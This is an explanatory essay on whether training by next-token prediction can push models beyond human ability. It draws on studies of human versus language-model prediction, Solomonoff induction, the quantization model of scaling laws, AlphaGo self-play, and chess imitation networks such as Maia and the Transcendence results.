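Until 2022, the figures in circulation suggested that people predicted text better than language models. One widely cited presentation gave humans a perplexity of about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3 (lower is better). *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed, rather than predicting text. The estimate came from fitting a curve that related those ratings to the perplexity of some weak language models, then extending the curve far beyond the data.

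Shlegeris and colleagues tested how well people predict the next token. On a website, 60 participants worked through random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3, scored higher than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores ranged from 26% to 32%.

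Part of the gap may have come from the unfamiliar units, since a person who knows which word is coming may not know how the model's vocabulary splits it. When the researchers counted only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because people had struggled with word fragments or because the filter removed rare names, which models know better than people do.

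A single best guess also reveals little about the rest of a person's probabilities, and prediction loss depends on how much probability the right token received. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities at every step, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game. Participants saw an opening of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next one. One was the true token, y, and the other, x, came from GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million adjustable numbers. The participants chose among 11 levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%, and their answers gave the ratio r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y), where h stands for human probabilities. Because those probabilities add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary,

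h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible token x. The researchers estimated this sum from a small sample of tokens, correcting for how often GPT-2 small would propose each one. They then put language models through the same procedure, including the rounding to 11 levels.

People again did worse, with a higher estimated perplexity than GPT-2 small. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game because it covers only 120 openings, assumes that all participants share the same probabilities, and heavily penalises people who are bad at expressing confidence as a number. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely, and conclude only that it is high. They think some people might beat a medium-sized model with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat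 a much larger one.

Language models have also predicted text better than people in other tests. In a study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite, GPT-2 correctly predicted 36% of the words in a podcast transcript, while the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), 13 people tried to predict 31 whole clauses in stories. ChatGPT predicted eight clauses that none of the six or seven people who tried each one got right. The test was small and ChatGPT may have memorised some of the stories, so the result adds little evidence.

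A website game measures deliberate guesses, but people may predict words better than they can report. Reading times capture predictions without asking for a guess, because people slow down at words they didn't expect. For years, researchers found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely its probabilities matched human reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) shows that this holds only up to a point, after which better models match reading times less well. A likely reason is that the models remember far more than readers do, both of what they have learned and of the text in front of them. If so, models also predict text better than people do automatically as they read.

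Language models therefore probably predicted the next token better than most people by about 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. People still wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probabilities to all the plausible ones. To do that, it helps to know spelling habits, website formats, rare names and much else that has no bearing on whether a text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

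A model may reason well because it imitates human reasoning. Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected such copying to become almost useless as models approach perfect prediction, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before then. A model could therefore predict text far better than any human while still relying on human methods for its most useful thinking.

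### Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor

Some arguments about prediction and superintelligence concern a perfect predictor, and theorists have a precise definition of one. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where a sequence comes from. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it by imagining a general-purpose computer that runs a program written by coin flips. The probability of a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

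M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, except those that only add unnecessary bits to a shorter program. Length is measured in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1.

Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated ten times. A 20-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 30-bit program might print 01 ten times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the odds that the next digit is 0 would be 1,024 to 1.

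The method's error bound follows from the loss formula. Let μ be the true source of the text, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This source is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so apart from a constant factor, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) ln 2

The left side is the method's total loss on the whole text, and −ln μ(x) is the loss of a predictor that knew the true probabilities from the start. The gap between them is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the text is. If describing the source took a million bits, the gap would be at most about 693,000, or less than 0.000001 per token over a trillion tokens.

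For a sequence with no randomness, Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the number of mistakes at about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most about 1,400 wrong predictions, even if the sequence never ends. When the source is random, *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) limits the total squared error in the probabilities to roughly the source's complexity times ln 2. Hutter notes in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that these guarantees are most useful for long sequences of low complexity. A predictor might make a great many errors on a source as complicated as human civilisation before the bound became useful.

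No computer can run this method. The sum includes infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without settling whether they will produce the required output. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a computer can approach the right value from below but can never determine how close it is.

The ideal predictor also ignores computing time, which is its biggest difference from a trained network. A program that factors numbers by trying every possible divisor is only a few lines long, so Solomonoff's method would learn to predict the list of primes after very few mistakes. A language model with the same program would still have to run it, and for large numbers it couldn't finish before the next token was due. The theory guarantees success for a predictor that considers every program and runs each one for as long as it needs, but it doesn't establish which programs a network of limited size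 will find when training adjusts its weights a little at a time.

Researchers disagree about whether language models nevertheless approximate the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on sequences produced by universal computers. They argue that good approximations are possible in principle, although an exact match would take infinite time, and suggest that a language model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its prompt may be a sign of a rough approximation. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, go further, arguing that training a language model is mathematically equivalent to a computable approximation of Solomonoff's M. They also show that the approximation never exceeds M. This is weak evidence that it is close to M, because a sum over some of the programs is always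 smaller than the sum over all of them, even if it leaves out nearly all the important ones.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that minimising prediction loss only fits a model to the probabilities in its data, and does not make it weigh programs by their length. They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion adjustable numbers, on streams of digits from a known set of programs. They compared these models with a simple method that predicts from how often each digit has appeared so far. If a predictor mixes many hypotheses and gives this counting method a weight of 0.10, its total loss can never exceed the method's by more than −log₂ 0.10, or 3.32 bits, for the same reason that Solomonoff's total gap is limited.

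None of the models stayed within 3.32 bits of the counting method. After 24 digits the best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three best levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture with a smaller weight on counting would, while others kept falling further behind. Larger models were not clearly closer to Solomonoff's weighting. This is good evidence against these models being Solomonoff predictors, though streams of digits are unlike most of their training text and the best current models are much stronger. It is not evidence of a ceiling at human level, because even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model that is surely far from the ideal, guessed the next token of ordinary web text more accurately than any of the 60 participants.

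## How much of the pressure reaches rare and difficult skills

A model can lower its prediction loss by learning to do things that the writers of its training text couldn't, but the reduction may be tiny. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a skill lowers it by the share of tokens where the skill helps, multiplied by the average reduction on those tokens.

The arithmetic is easier in bits, which use base 2 logarithms instead of natural ones. One bit equals 0.69 in the units used so far. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token's loss in bits is also the least space a program could use to store that token with the help of the model's predictions. If the loss falls by 2 bits, the model's probability for the right token has quadrupled, for instance from 0.2 to 0.8.

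A skill that saves 2 bits on one token in ten million, perhaps the ability to find the next step in an advanced proof, lowers the average loss by 2 × 10⁻⁷ bits per token. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis* gives an example of a more common skill, a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't match pronouns to names has to guess between "he" and "she", so learning to match them saves one bit. If such a pronoun comes up once in 200 tokens (an invented figure), this skill lowers the average loss by 0.005 bits per token, 25,000 times as much as the proof skill.

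Both numbers are much smaller than the differences between real models. Greene used the Qwen3 family of language models to compress news articles from 2026, which were published after the models were released. The version with 14 billion adjustable numbers compressed the articles to 0.60 bits per byte, and the version with 0.6 billion compressed them to 0.80. A token is about four bytes, so the larger model saves 0.8 bits per token, which is four million times what the proof skill would save.

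A badly predicted step in a proof changes the model as much as a badly predicted pronoun does, however rare such steps are. But they are, on average, ten million tokens apart, and training on the tokens in between can undo some of what the model learned. The length of training therefore matters as well as how rare the skill is. Over ten trillion tokens, the proof skill would come up a million times, which is a lot of practice, but a skill that helps on one token in a trillion would come up only ten times.

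### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling laws on this arithmetic. They assume that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a method of calculation. Models learn the quanta that save the most loss first, and the share of tokens that depend on the k-th quantum falls as a power of its rank:

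p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one skill, and has an average loss of b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has the loss

L(n) = a + (b − a) Σ p(k), summed over every k greater than n

Replacing the sum with an integral gives n^(−α)/α for the unlearned tail, so

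L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The second term shrinks as the model learns more skills, while the constant *a*, which is the entropy floor in the theory, stays the same. When researchers fit such a curve to real models, *a* can also include loss from regularities that no network of that design would learn.

If each skill takes up C adjustable numbers, a network with N of them has room for N/C skills, and the loss above the constant falls as N^(−α). Michaud and colleagues also assume that a model needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it. A model trained on D tokens then learns every skill up to the rank n where D · p(n) = τ. That rank grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss above the constant falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Measured scaling laws have the same form, a power law plus a constant.

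Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 for Pythia, a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion adjustable numbers. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the curve. At this value of α, halving the loss above the constant takes about 4,200 times as many adjustable numbers, provided data is plentiful. The proof skill, needed on one token in ten million, would rank around 280,000th. Skills rarer than that would together still account for about a third of the loss that a model could remove.

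The theory works well on an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues designed to satisfy its assumptions. The task has 500 puzzles, some far more common than others, and in each one the network must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular digits is odd or even. Networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly from most to least common, yet the average loss fell smoothly.

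The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on about ten million tokens and found a few that Pythia models suddenly began to predict well at a certain size. Predictions of most tokens improved gradually, which could mean that each token depends on many skills or that the skills aren't separate pieces. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change a small model in training, as a rough guide to which tokens depend on the same skill. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

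### How skills build on one another

Later work supports the idea that a smooth average can hide sudden progress. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. For the same reason, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts task performance from individual token losses as well as their average.

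The assumption that skills are independent has held up less well. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for mostly ignoring how skills combine, and adds that the quanta that researchers find often don't match any skill a person would recognise. *Neural Dynamics* reviews one study that found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and another, by Michaud and colleagues, that found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

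A step in an advanced proof is rare, but it may need algebra, mathematical notation and the ability to keep track of assumptions, which also help predict far more common text. If the model has already learned these, it needs the one token in ten million only to learn how to combine them. The original arithmetic would then greatly underestimate how easily a model could learn the skill. It remains accurate for skills that share little with common ones.

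The amount of training text also limits what a larger network can gain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to cases where a developer runs out of new text. The network's size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of skills the network can learn, and repeating the same text doesn't add rare skills that are missing from it.

### Whether the last bits are the deepest

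Branwen drew a more optimistic conclusion from the shrinking savings, arguing that "the last bits are deepest." The later savings come from avoiding subtle mistakes, such as calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. Branwen put the loss from such mistakes at less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, but thought avoiding them requires real understanding. Similarly, nearly everyone handles everyday actions well, but one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* also suggests that small improvements in loss could be disproportionately valuable.

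A skill can be far more valuable to a user than the loss it saves would suggest, but training ignores that value and treats a bit saved by reasoning the same as a bit saved by remembering a name. Suppose that the name of a minor football ground also matters on one token in ten million, and that knowing it saves 10 bits. Memorising the name then lowers the loss five times as much as learning the proof skill. The last reductions in loss come partly from learning a great many obscure facts like this one.

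Branwen's example also comes up much more often in text than the proof skill. At four characters to a token, the proof skill saves 5 × 10⁻⁸ bits per character, about 2,000 times less than Branwen's ten-thousandth of a bit. The argument is therefore strongest for general abilities that help a little in many places, such as following cause and effect. If such an ability saves 0.01 bits on one token in a hundred, it lowers the average loss by 10⁻⁴ bits per token, 500 times as much as the proof skill. Training puts much more pressure on a model to learn general reasoning than to learn the reasoning that only a few specialists use.

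Branwen's essay put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and attributed the remaining gap between models and people to missing abilities such as common sense. But even small models that reasoned poorly beat people in the guessing games that Shlegeris and colleagues ran, so a loss below the human level doesn't show that a model has learned those abilities.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepted that more computation would keep lowering the loss and might bring it all the way to the entropy floor. nost also accepted that a model which understood every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human abilities, including the ability to write a textbook on étale cohomology, a specialised branch of mathematics. But nost doubted that any of this would happen fast enough to matter, because the important abilities might depend on a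 final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits, the average over a billion tokens has a sampling error of about 0.0001 bits, which is 500 times the saving from the proof skill. A test of average loss could easily miss a model's progress in advanced mathematics, while a few hundred proof problems would reveal it. nost also wrongly forecast that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. But developers of the later models also changed the training text and added rewards, so the failed forecast doesn't show that predicting ordinary web text would have been enough to produce the new abilities.

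### One pass per token

Frequency and savings don't account for the computation a prediction requires. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, sends each token through a fixed series of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion adjustable numbers, so it performs roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions per token, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a problem that took the writer hours to solve.

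A longer text gives the model more computation in total, because it can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens, but information still passes through only 96 layers on the way to a prediction. Suppose a calculation has a thousand steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If the text includes the working, every intermediate result is a token, and the model has to predict only one step at a time. If the text gives only the final digit, the model has to do the whole calculation in one pass. Unless there is a shortcut, it can do no better than guess, with an average loss of about 3.3 bits if all ten digits are equally likely.

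Those 3.3 bits are part of the gap above the entropy floor, because the text determines the digit. But training improves a network through small adjustments that each lower the loss, and no such adjustment lets a 96-layer network carry out a thousand steps. So the arithmetic overstates the pressure to learn skills that take long calculation. It is more accurate for mathematics with the working written out, but much written mathematics omits most of it.

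A Go network also has only one pass to propose moves, but during self-play it learns from the result of a search that runs the network hundreds of times. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) also describes this arrangement for the board game Hex. A writer's conclusion, too, takes far more computation than a language model can do in one pass. Unlike the search, though, the writer's thinking doesn't start from the model's current guesses or improve when the model does.

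### Why the pressure moves in Go

Equal players have mastered the same basics, so the result of a match between them depends on the skills at the edge of their ability. Suppose a player learns to gain one extra point in the endgame. If beginners' final margins are spread evenly between a 50-point loss and a 50-point win, the extra point changes the result of about one game in 100. If experts' margins are spread evenly between a 3-point loss and a 3-point win, it changes about one game in six. The pressure to learn the same skill therefore grows almost seventeenfold as players get better at everything else.

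Prediction has a weaker version of this effect. A model that already predicts a token with near certainty has almost nothing left to gain from it, so training concentrates on what the model still gets wrong. Michaud and colleagues found that tokens with almost no loss are by far the most common but contribute little to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Some of that loss comes from unpredictable names or odd word choices, and it remains however good the model gets. The proof skill is also still needed for only one token in ten million, because the model's progress doesn't change the text. In self-play, stronger players reach different positions, so a tactic that beginners never encounter may become routine.

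Frequency still affects what programs learn in self-play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tested the quantization model on AlphaZero programs for four board games. They counted how often each position came up and found a power law much like the one for words in a language. The power law arises mainly from the rules, because every game starts from the same position and then branches. In Connect Four, the programs judged frequent positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the rare ones come late in the game and are much easier for a conventional program to solve. The errors rose smoothly with rarity, without the sharp steps that the quantization model assumes.

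In Connect Four, the frequent positions are also the important ones. In Oware, a game of capturing seeds, many games end with nearly empty boards, so some trivial endings are among the most frequent positions. Beyond a certain size, larger networks evaluated these endings better but the openings worse, and they played worse overall. Neumann and Gros suspect that the networks forgot the openings because the estimated values of those positions kept shifting during training, while the values of the endings stayed fixed. Self-play therefore doesn't automatically focus training on the skill that would win the most games.

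### The signal in a token, a game and a searched move

Text provides far more feedback than the results of games. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on training large models, notes that the feedback from each token can be as large as the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The table uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Unit of training | What the system learns | Most it can learn |
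|---|---|---|
| One token of text | Which token came next | 15.6 bits |
| One game of Go | Who won | 1 bit |
| One searched move | Which moves the search preferred | 8.5 bits, if the search settles on one of 362 moves |

How much information an answer actually provides depends on how surprising it is. A token the model gave a probability of 0.8 provides only 0.32 bits, while a game between equal opponents always provides close to 1 bit. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). Their results contain at most 4.9 million bits in total, or about 600 kilobytes, the size of a long novel.

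But all of those bits are about winning at Go. A language model has to read ten million tokens, or about 75 novels, to get 2 bits about the proof skill. Text provides far more feedback in total, but it is spread over everything people write about.

Moves found by search make up for much of the scarcity of game results. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo learned from 241 million positions in 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions for each result. Wu writes that there is "only one noisy binary result per entire game", and explains that longer searches give better moves to learn from but leave time for fewer games, and so fewer results. KataGo searches thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns and plays the others quickly, which allows more games while still providing good moves to learn from.

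KataGo also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board at the end. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone can't show. In Wu's experiments, this extra target still sped up learning when the program was about as strong as a human professional. It makes the feedback on Go more like the feedback on text, with many detailed answers instead of a single result, all relevant to the game.

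### Changing the text to change the pressure

A fixed text doesn't change as a model improves, but a developer can choose a different one. *Scaling is Subtler* describes how a model trained on unfiltered web pages learns forum styles and celebrity gossip before any serious mathematics, because there is much more of them. This order has little to do with what people find difficult. Good models often have a lower perplexity on hard mathematics than on ordinary web text, because a reader who understands the mathematics can predict a proof more easily than a stranger's blog.

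A companion essay, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), estimates how much data selection could reduce the resources needed to learn a rare skill. Suppose advanced mathematics is around the millionth most useful thing to learn from ordinary web pages. If a developer filters the pages and adds artificial mathematics until the subject ranks between the ten-thousandth and the hundred-thousandth, a model should reach the same ability with a tenth to a hundredth of the resources. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they agree with the quantization model, in which the network size needed to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's rank. In the earlier example, making the proof skill 100 times as frequent raises its saving from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per token.

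Developers can also choose training text based on how skills build on one another. *Neural Dynamics* describes Skill-It, a 2023 method that identifies which skills help a model learn others and sets the mixture of text accordingly. Neumann and Gros mention a similar result in chess, where networks solved more puzzles when trained on every position equally often than when trained on positions as often as people played them.

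When a developer selects the training text, the model still learns by prediction, but the selection partly serves the purpose of a reward in reinforcement learning because the developer has decided which skills matter. Selection also makes the model worse at whatever the developer leaves out, at least for a given model size and amount of training. Losses on the selected and original text aren't comparable, so a more capable model may have a higher or lower loss.

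Training on text can select for a skill only if the text contains it. *Whence the Fractals* says that existing text hardly ever records work such as new proofs and long software projects from beginning to end. Developers can pay experts to write such examples or copy them from a stronger model. However, artificial text can look complicated even when a simple process produced it, and a model that has learned the process has nothing more to learn from the text. The essay predicts that developers will go beyond the best available examples by having models attempt tasks and training them on the occasional successes, which requires a way to recognise success.

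## The same game learned by predicting moves and by winning

Board games have a clear winner, and people have recorded many millions of games. Researchers can therefore train one network to predict people's moves in a game and a similar network to win the same game, then compare the results.

### Human moves and self-play in Go

DeepMind compared the two methods while developing AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. The loss had the same form as in self-play, but the target for each position was the move the human had played instead of the search probabilities π. DeepMind gave less weight to predicting the winner, to keep the network from memorising the games' results.

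DeepMind then tested the networks on a separate collection of professional games. Blocks are groups of layers, so the 40-block network is about twice as deep as the others. The error in predicting the winner ranges from 0 to 1, and a network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25.

| Network | Training time | Professionals' moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
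|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves, 20 blocks | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human moves was the best at predicting what professionals would play, while both self-play networks were better at predicting who would win. (DeepMind's discussion of the results has the second comparison the other way round, but the error figures favour self-play.)

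The human-trained program also played better at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training and went on to become much stronger.

A network can improve its predictions of human games by giving a high probability to a popular but inferior move. In self-play, the same move loses games, so training makes it less likely. For example, after 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also often play, but it later switched to a variation they had not known. The switch presumably made it a better player but a worse predictor of professionals' moves.

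The experiment shows that the better predictor of human moves can be the weaker player. It doesn't show how well such a predictor can play, because the human games came from amateurs and a network trained on professional games might have played better.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from searching during play. DeepMind rated the version trained for 40 days at 5,185 with search. When its network played its most likely move without searching, the rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. A fair comparison of two networks therefore has to use search for both or for neither.

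### Starting from human moves and then learning to win

DeepMind trained the versions of AlphaGo that beat the European champion and then Lee Sedol both to predict human moves and to win. It first trained a network to predict experts' moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A second network learned from the program's games against itself to predict the winner. During a match, a tree search used both networks. These victories therefore don't show how strong a program can become if it is trained only to predict human moves.

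AlphaGo Master is a closer test of whether starting from human games limits a program. It used the same self-play algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind first trained it on human games. Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so learning from people first did not limit it to their level. It then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. That loss is only weak evidence that starting from human games did lasting harm, because Master also relied on handmade features that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

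Developers train language models in a similar order, first on human text and later with rewards. Master shows that this order can produce superhuman play when the reward is reliable and the program can practise as much as it needs.

### Chess networks that predict people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, to predict human moves, including mistakes. They trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million games from the chess website Lichess between players in one narrow band of ratings. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

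The researchers tested each network on about 500,000 positions from every rating band. The Maia networks were most accurate for players close to the level they had trained on, predicting 51% to 53% of those players' moves. Leela never exceeded 46% and Stockfish 41%, although both engines could play far better than the people in the test. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched weakened it but did not make its moves more human. Its strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves.

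Maia was also better than Leela at predicting bad mistakes. Predicting which blunder an 1100-rated player will make doesn't help a program win, but it lowers Maia's training loss. Tree search makes AlphaZero strong, but adding just ten simulations of it lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The quantity of data doesn't explain the difference between Maia and Leela. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000. A Maia network was trained on the same number of games, but these were played by amateurs, so it learned to play as amateurs do.

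Later networks predict people's moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that uses both players' ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a test where the original networks predicted 51.6% and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. Part of the improvement came from a network design better suited to the geometry of a chessboard.

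A network can predict single moves accurately and still play whole games at the wrong level. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, found that Maia-3 plays too strongly when it is meant to imitate weak players. Another network, Allie 2.0, was the best predictor overall, but its strength drifted at both low and high ratings. Marcus rated his own bot best at matching human strength, so the ranking warrants some caution. There is a known way for a network that imitates people to play better than they do.

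### How a predictor can beat everyone it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chess games from Lichess between players below a rating cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network had 50 million adjustable numbers and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It never saw the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To estimate its strength, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels. It lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

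The results depended on how the program chose a move from the network's probabilities. It can draw moves exactly as often as the network predicts them, or it can favour the likelier ones. A setting called the temperature, T, controls this. In its usual form, it changes the probability p(a) of each move to

p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the moves. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches 0 the program almost always plays the likeliest move.

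At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps. The network with the cap of 1000 learned from some of the weakest players on the site but played at about the average level at the lower temperature.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfect predictor can't do this at a temperature of 1. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data for every position, and player i's moves earn an average reward of R(i). A network that predicts these players perfectly and draws its moves from the predicted probabilities earns

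(R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)) / k

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the network does no better than the best player.

Low temperature removes this limit by turning the players' choices into a vote. Suppose each position has one right move. In the first position below, 40% of players find it, and the rest are split evenly among six mistakes. In the second, only 25% find it, because 60% make the same mistake, and the remaining 15% are split evenly among three others.

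| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right move | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the most common mistake | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance that the program is right at T = 1 | 40% | 25% |
| Chance that it is right at T = 0.5 | 73% | 15% |
| Chance that it is right as T approaches 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first position, few players make any one mistake, so the right move is the most common choice even though most players miss it. In the second, the trap is the most common choice, and lowering the temperature makes the program play it every time.

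Whether the program outplays the people it learned from depends on how common each kind of position is. Let s be the share of positions where people's mistakes are scattered. A player with these odds chooses the right move in a fraction 0.40s + 0.25(1 − s) of all positions, while a program that always plays the likeliest move is right in a fraction s. If all mistakes matter equally, the program does better when s is above about 0.29, so it can outplay those people even if it is wrong in most positions.

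In real games some mistakes matter much more than others. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the moves and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the program's estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in a small number of positions. This fits the idea that a weak player plays reasonably until a blunder decides the game, because different players blunder in different places.

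The network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Stronger players make fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove, and their weaknesses are more often gaps in knowledge that they all share. Consistent with this, players' choices in common positions varied less as the cap rose. However, all three networks were small and played without seeing the board. The other two also reached only about 1500, so the networks' own limits might be partly responsible.

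Even when this method works, it depends on moves that people already play fairly often. If nearly everyone overlooks the best move, the model gives it almost no probability, and a lower temperature brings that probability closer to zero. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Combining what different people know

Voting is one way to outperform every individual source. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it and two others in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. The researchers invented every fact, so they knew exactly what each expert got right, and no model could have learned the facts beforehand.

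In the voting case, each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer.

The second method relies on people writing mostly about what they know. A lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to answer a legal question, so a model that imitates whoever usually answers each kind of question can be better than either of them overall. For experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which beats both must satisfy

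E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers a given question, g is the probability that this expert wrote the answer in the training text, and E is the average over all questions. The experts who answer a question must therefore tend to be the ones who know it better. With enough experts, the models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. A model can learn the right answer even if most people share the same misconception, provided that they seldom write about it. This selection is probably more useful for text than for chess, where players can't skip a position they don't understand.

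The third method combines facts from different experts. One expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, but neither would know where the company's founder was born. After training on similar combinations, a model with a billion adjustable numbers answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on common answers. It answered more than 60% correctly when it could write down the intermediate fact first.

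Models in the third experiment gave correct answers that no expert could have given, but those answers followed from facts the experts had supplied. The framework of Abreu and colleagues does not cover the discovery of new skills. A strong chess player, by contrast, needs to find good plans that may not be a combination of anything in amateurs' games.

### Predicting an engine instead of people

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used 10 million human games from Lichess but replaced the players' choices with the judgement of Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single computer about 24 years.

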